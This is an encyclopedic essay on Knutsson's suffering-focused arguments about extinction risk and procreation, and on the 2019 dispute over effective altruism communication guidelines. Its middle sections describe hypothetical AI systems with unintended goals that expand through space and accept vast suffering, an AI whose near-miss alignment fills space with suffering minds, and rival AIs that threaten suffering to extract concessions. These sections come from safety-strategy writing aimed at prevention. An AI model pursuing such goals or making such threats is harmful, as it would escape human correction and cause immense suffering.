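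In a draft on moderate acts that affect human extinction, Knutsson (2022) also sets aside the question of whether an omission can cause extinction, because he thinks the answer would not help much in judging which acts are permissible. He argues that a person can give extinction less weight in a decision without wanting it to happen. This answers the charge of bad motives, but someone who dies in a preventable pandemic may still have a complaint.

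### Whether the argument condemns having children and saving lives

Ordinary parents also expose someone to a risk of great harm without consent. Magnusson (2022), in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism*, considers three principles that might make this wrong. A ban on imposing a highly probable catastrophe would still allow most people to have children, because their children are unlikely to have lives that bad. A ban on imposing any risk of catastrophe, however small, would also rule out driving and flying. Magnusson finds the third principle most promising. It forbids imposing a risk of catastrophe on someone without consent unless this is necessary for that person's essential interests, such as staying alive or avoiding extreme pain. Life-saving surgery on an unconscious patient meets this condition, but having a child never does, because a child who is never created has no interests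 to protect.

Magnusson does not think even this version is proven. People may be allowed to impose such risks to protect themselves or others, as when someone throws a live grenade back out of the window. Parents may perhaps be allowed to put a gifted child through years of rigorous musical training that could leave her miserable or make her a great pianist. He also mentions the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that the value of people's projects depends on others living on after them, which might justify having enough children to keep humanity going. Knutsson would be wary of that defence, because he thinks it looks selfish for a group to preserve itself at the expense of future individuals.

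Knutsson's premises make procreation harder to justify but do not forbid it, and he does not conclude that it is always wrong. He does say that not creating beings is an exceptionally effective way to prevent personal disasters. One of his objections to plans for a vast future is that the victims and beneficiaries of alternative distant futures are different people. This objection does not apply to ordinary procreation, because the child who might suffer is the same child who might have a good life. A person could therefore accept much of his argument about the distant future and still think that most parents do nothing wrong.

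Some philosophers would not consider an implication against procreation a flaw in the argument. Vance argues in *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* that procreation imposes an unjustifiably high risk of severe harm even when the child's life will be worth living overall. In a doctoral thesis at Southampton, Narayanan (2026) defends a risk argument of this kind against the objection that it makes no sense to speak of consent before birth.

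Saving lives raises a similar problem, since a person who survives may buy animal products or have children who will face risks. Knutsson acknowledges this but does not advise against rescuing people. He points to the many personal disasters we can prevent without much effect on how many beings exist, such as chronic joint pain in an older person, non-lethal crime, or painful but non-lethal diseases among wild animals. These are good places to start for someone who wants to help at little risk. But they leave open whether a doctor should count a child's possible descendants against saving the child, and few people would accept that the doctor should.

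### The measures he favours

Most of the measures that pass Knutsson's test would also appeal to people who want humanity to survive. He includes safety mechanisms for AI systems if they also reduce s-risks. Someone who gives enough weight to extinction might consider such a mechanism second best, and he accepts that there could then be a trade-off.

He gives more space to moral improvement, which might come through learning, changes in society or moral bioenhancement (using biomedical techniques to improve people's moral character). Compassion is the most obvious trait to encourage, in Schopenhauer's sense of a direct desire to relieve others' suffering. Knutsson adds caution, an aversion to inequality, and a kind of contentment that includes thinking that there are already enough people and that a planet without sentient beings is fine as it is. People who believe in positive value are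 unlikely to consider the spread of such contentment an improvement.

His other main recommendation, preventing the most dangerous conflicts, is connected with his answer to people who would put present suffering first. They might say that someone in agony now has a more immediate claim than the possible victims of a distant future, and that a decent person responds to it with empathy. Knutsson thinks that significant resources should go to reducing ongoing suffering, but he does not accept this argument as an objection to a strong focus on s-risks. He suggests looking for ways to do both. Reducing poverty and oppression now might make later conflicts less dangerous. Helping the victims of wars of aggression or revenge in ways that relieve their suffering and strengthen their defences might make such wars less rewarding and discourage future aggressors.

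Whether such aid reduces s-risks will depend on the war. Better defences may deter the next attack, but arming a country against a great power could cause the kind of escalating war that Knutsson wants to prevent. In his 2022 draft, Knutsson observed that someone extremely concerned about extinction might be less willing to help a country under attack, for fear of escalation. Someone mainly concerned about s-risks could have the same fear, and Knutsson gives no evidence about whether deterrence or escalation is more likely.

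## How his arguments have figured in s-risk strategy

An AI that killed all humans would not necessarily end suffering, since it might create new minds that suffer while working for it. Suffering could also continue on a vast scale if people kept control of AI, because they might use it cruelly or not care what happened to the minds it created. Someone whose main concern is severe suffering therefore can't simply adopt the usual aim of AI safety, which is to stop AI from destroying or permanently disempowering humanity. Researchers other than Knutsson have done the detailed strategic work on this problem, and some of them reached priorities close to his through different reasoning.

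### What AI alignment would and would not prevent

Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals that its designers intend. Lukas Gloor, who like Knutsson worked at the Foundational Research Institute, asked in 2018 how valuable alignment is to people who mainly want to prevent bad outcomes. Gloor first considers an AI whose goals have nothing to do with human values. More resources help with almost any goal, so such an AI would probably expand into space. It would not aim to cause suffering but would accept any amount of it for the slightest gain. It might simulate the evolution of life in enough detail that the simulated animals suffer, or run vast numbers of subordinate programs that learn through something like pain. Gloor thinks that even a 5 per cent chance that digital minds can suffer would matter a great deal, given how many there might be.

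An AI that cared about suffering would run fewer such simulations and design its workers to be happy most of the time. This is a strong reason to work on alignment, but an attempt that almost succeeds could be worse than one that fails completely. Suppose designers tell an AI to create as many happy minds as possible but give it a faulty idea of happiness. It might fill space with minds that suffer, whereas an AI with a random goal would have less reason to create so many minds. DiGiovanni gives a harmless example of a related error in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it maximise them. Such a mistake is dangerous only in a system that already treats the thing to be avoided as important.

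DiGiovanni concludes that alignment seems neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. Humans with an obedient AI might spread life through space without preventing the suffering in it, and a malevolent ruler could use such an AI to cause suffering deliberately. Preventing the worst outcomes may also require only rough control over an AI's goals, which could be easier than making it share human values. DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks. Gloor is a little more favourable, rating it roughly neutral or slightly positive when researchers ignore the worst failures and strongly positive when they take care to avoid them.

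Gloor and DiGiovanni therefore both prefer work aimed at particular failures. Gloor recommends AI systems that people can still correct after noticing a mistake, and suggests that early systems should help to keep the world stable without trying to embody human values in full. DiGiovanni puts more emphasis on conflict between AIs. If one AI wants to prevent suffering, a rival might threaten to cause suffering to extract concessions. One proposed defence is to give the AI a "surrogate goal", an added preference about something harmless, so that a rival will threaten that instead. The defence works only if rivals find the surrogate goal as useful a target as the original.

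In his brief remarks on AI, Knutsson also favours safety mechanisms directed at s-risks and wants to avoid arms races and escalating conflicts. This similarity is not evidence that he influenced the others. DiGiovanni's guide cites him once, when describing moral views that give intense suffering absolute priority. The cited work is a 2016 essay on value lexicality, the idea that some things matter more than any amount of certain others, and the citation is unrelated to AI. Gloor and Knutsson may well have influenced each other in conversation, but Knutsson's argument about imposing risk can't have been a source for Gloor's essay, which appeared seven years earlier.

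### The value of preventing other kinds of extinction

A pandemic or nuclear war that killed everyone would leave no AI behind to settle space. For Gloor, the value of preventing pandemics and nuclear wars depends on how likely any survivors would be to rebuild and eventually settle space anyway, and on whether a rebuilt civilisation would be more dangerous than the present one. Gloor guesses that large catastrophes would only delay settlement in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of cases, so that preventing all of them would make settlement 10 to 20 per cent more likely. A rebuilt civilisation might well have worse values or be more prone to arms races, which is a reason to prevent catastrophes, but Gloor tentatively judges that this reason is not strong enough. On this view, people focused on suffering have little reason to work on these risks, and some of the work might even be harmful by their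 standards.

Gloor nevertheless accepts such work as part of a fair compromise with the many people who care about humanity's survival, and recommends offsetting any harm through efforts to reduce s-risks elsewhere. Both he and Knutsson, in his later position, would welcome a peace treaty that made extinction and s-risks less likely. But Gloor's compromise could include a measure that slightly increases s-risks, provided that other work makes up for it. Knutsson's limit applies to the measure itself, because reducing a different risk does not mean that the people exposed to this one have consented to it.

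Gloor and Knutsson are closer on the argument that survival keeps options open. This argument holds that if suffering-focused views are correct, wiser descendants can discover this and decide not to settle space. Gloor answers that such descendants would avoid most disasters anyway, and that the danger lies in futures where the option is worthless because people like them never gain control. Knutsson makes a similar objection to Parfit, and DiGiovanni's guide includes a version of Gloor's answer. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks the option settles the matter, though Gloor grants that the option has some value.

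In 2018, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued that reducing the risk of human extinction from causes other than AI has positive expected value. They thought future people would tend to have values that present people would endorse on reflection, and the technology to act on them. For readers who care mostly about suffering, they added that less compassionate beings might settle the same region of space if humans die out, while surviving humans might relieve suffering on other planets. They also argued that measures against extinction tend to prevent smaller catastrophes and encourage cooperation.

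DiGiovanni published a long critique in 2021, part of which concerns values. If happiness and suffering simply add up, a world of flawless, very happy lives can be worse than one where a huge number of people do nothing but suffer, as long as the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and DiGiovanni takes it as a reason to doubt that happiness can always make up for extreme suffering.

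The rest of the critique is mainly about predictions. Even if human settlement of space would be bad overall, human survival could still be the lesser evil if *p* × *x* is greater than 1, where *p* is the probability that other beings settle the region if humans die out, and *x* is how many times worse their settlement would be. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put *p* at 30 per cent, so *x* would have to be above 3.3. DiGiovanni sees no firm evidence that other beings would be that much worse, and adds that they would probably arrive later and reach less of the universe.

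The estimate of how much suffering humans would relieve in space is just as uncertain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future people will spend 40 times as much on aims that present people would endorse as on opposite aims. DiGiovanni considers 10 to 1 the highest ratio anyone should assume, which is enough to reverse their result. Both ratios are guesses, but the critique does show that the positive estimate is fragile. DiGiovanni also concludes that other work on the long-term future, especially reducing s-risks, is more promising than preventing extinction. That does not follow from the fragility alone, because it also depends on how much the other work can achieve. The critique does not support increasing extinction risk, which DiGiovanni explicitly opposes. Another reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, points out that the value of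 preventing extinction also depends on whether a catastrophe would kill wild animals as well as humans.

Knutsson played a modest part in this exchange. DiGiovanni thanks him and six others for comments on the critique, without saying which points, if any, came from him. A note also refers readers to Knutsson's writings for defences of suffering-focused ethics.

### The 2019 dispute over communication guidelines

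Many people in these debates belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Most of its members who plan for the distant future want humanity to survive and flourish. In March 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation, which ran the Foundational Research Institute, drafted advice on how to write about astronomical suffering without damaging relations with these members. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) generally recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall.

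Vollmer and colleagues worried that some readers might combine three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that one should always maximise expected value by one's own judgement whatever other people think, and that one should take such ideas literally and act on them. Someone who held all three might try to cause human extinction. The foundation already discouraged the second belief and regarded the third as central to effective altruism, so it chose to promote the first less. Vollmer and colleagues argued that violence would be wrong, would probably fail or backfire, and would shut suffering-focused researchers out of work on AI alignment. They expected cooperation to bring joint research retreats, better access to donors and more attention to s-risks in other people's writing.

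The advice covered everything from social media to scholarly publications. Vollmer and colleagues told authors who still wanted to discuss whether the future would be bad to go "beyond academic norms" in presenting the best opposing arguments, to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context, and to consider circulating risky texts privately. But they did not ask anyone to lie, and they told authors to choose honesty if it conflicted with cooperation. The guidelines' page about risky content links to Knutsson's paper on the world destruction argument.

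In a companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked people who write about the long-term future to acknowledge that it might contain great suffering even if humanity survives. Beckstead also asked them to mention goals other than survival, such as preventing AI arms races, and to point out when an argument assumes that creating many flourishing generations is very valuable. Anyone writing a foundational work was asked to consider getting comments from someone familiar with s-risks. Several leading organisations and philosophers in effective altruism endorsed the document.

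The two sides made unequal concessions. Beckstead asked optimists to state their assumptions and avoid implying that survival guarantees a good future. He did not ask them to stop arguing that the future would be good overall, while Vollmer and colleagues discouraged pessimists from arguing the opposite.

Knutsson saw both documents in July, while employed at Stockholm University. He refused to endorse them, and in October he published an essay (Knutsson 2019) objecting that they suppressed ideas and undermined open debate. He complained that the arrangement was not public and that the foundation's guidelines suggested citing works by several people who had written or endorsed the companion document. He alleged that a manager at the foundation asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his world destruction paper, which a journal had already accepted, and dropped the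 matter when he said no. He also wrote that he was essentially told he could probably get funding in future if he followed the guidelines.

His most serious suspicion concerned a $1,000,000 grant that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, awarded the foundation in July 2019. The grant's web page listed the person who wrote the companion guidelines as one of two investigators. Knutsson gathered from a conversation that the foundation might not have received the grant without writing its own guidelines. He asked the funder whether it had made the grant on the condition that the foundation not endorse pessimistic views, and it replied that it had nothing to add to the web page. Knutsson (2019) also published a record of his questions to the foundation. According to his summary, a co-director first replied that he could not share further information, and then that the foundation was not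 interested in engaging with him on the issue.

The foundation made both documents public that December. It confirmed that it had developed them with a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, and said it expected its own guidelines to increase interest in s-risks among major funders, citing the grant as an example. It also admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner. These statements support Knutsson's claim that the two organisations coordinated, and they link the guidelines to funders' interest. They do not establish that the grant came with a condition, or that anyone at Open Philanthropy wanted to silence pessimists.

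Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the whole motive, because people who endorsed the companion guidelines had promoted moral views that could themselves justify killing for the sake of a better future. Beckstead did address this danger by recommending that authors discuss moral uncertainty and the risks of acting alone. There is some reason to worry more about pessimists, since a lone extremist could more easily help destroy humanity than replace it with happier beings. That may justify care in how people write about extinction, but it is a weaker reason for academics not to say what they think the future is worth. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that most researchers focused on suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. Outsiders could not easily check this if the researchers who disagreed kept quiet.

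### Later uses of his work

Outside this dispute, Knutsson's arguments have had little documented uptake, mostly in discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where members of the movement debate priorities. In September 2019, richard_ngo (2019), in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, quoted the case from Knutsson's world destruction paper in which someone kills and replaces everyone on Earth. A commenter explained that Knutsson was drawing a parallel, not claiming that the objection was decisive on its own. Another concluded that even people with extreme utilitarian views have reason to reassure others, for example by visibly giving up the pursuit of unaccountable power. Knutsson also took part in the discussion. According to his October essay, a manager at the foundation told him that he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world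 destruction" framing.

Three years later, in a draft essay, Knutsson (2022) criticised what he calls the Oxford style of effective altruism, which he associates with total utilitarianism, plans for a vast future in space and a strategic pursuit of influence. He suggests that it may have drawn people away from preventing present suffering and violence, and that its conduct may have put others off altruistic work altogether. He responds to the possible defence that the movement has also raised money for the poor by arguing that efforts to make aid more effective were already under way and would probably have continued without Oxford's philosophers. His example is a 1993 World Bank project that compared the cost-effectiveness of health measures.

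He offers both effects as possibilities and gives no figures for either. Measuring the diversion would require knowing what these donors and researchers would otherwise have done. The complaint also applies in part to work on s-risks, which takes time and money from relieving present suffering to address a distant and uncertain future. Knutsson can say that s-risk work at least aims to prevent suffering, but it helps people in pain today no more than planning to settle space does.

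His 2025 paper appeared on the forum within about a week of its publication. From 17 to 23 March, the forum held *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), on whether additional work does more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which humanity survives. Another user posted a link to Knutsson's paper, quoted his limit on measures against extinction and guessed that he would side with improving the future. The post scored 20, while three others listed on the debate's page scored 24, 36 and 47.

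The guess is plausible, but the limit Knutsson discusses in the paper concerns which measures people may use, while the forum debate was about where additional effort does the most good. A person could accept the limit and still devote everything to preventing extinction, for instance by working on a treaty that makes both nuclear war and s-risks less likely.
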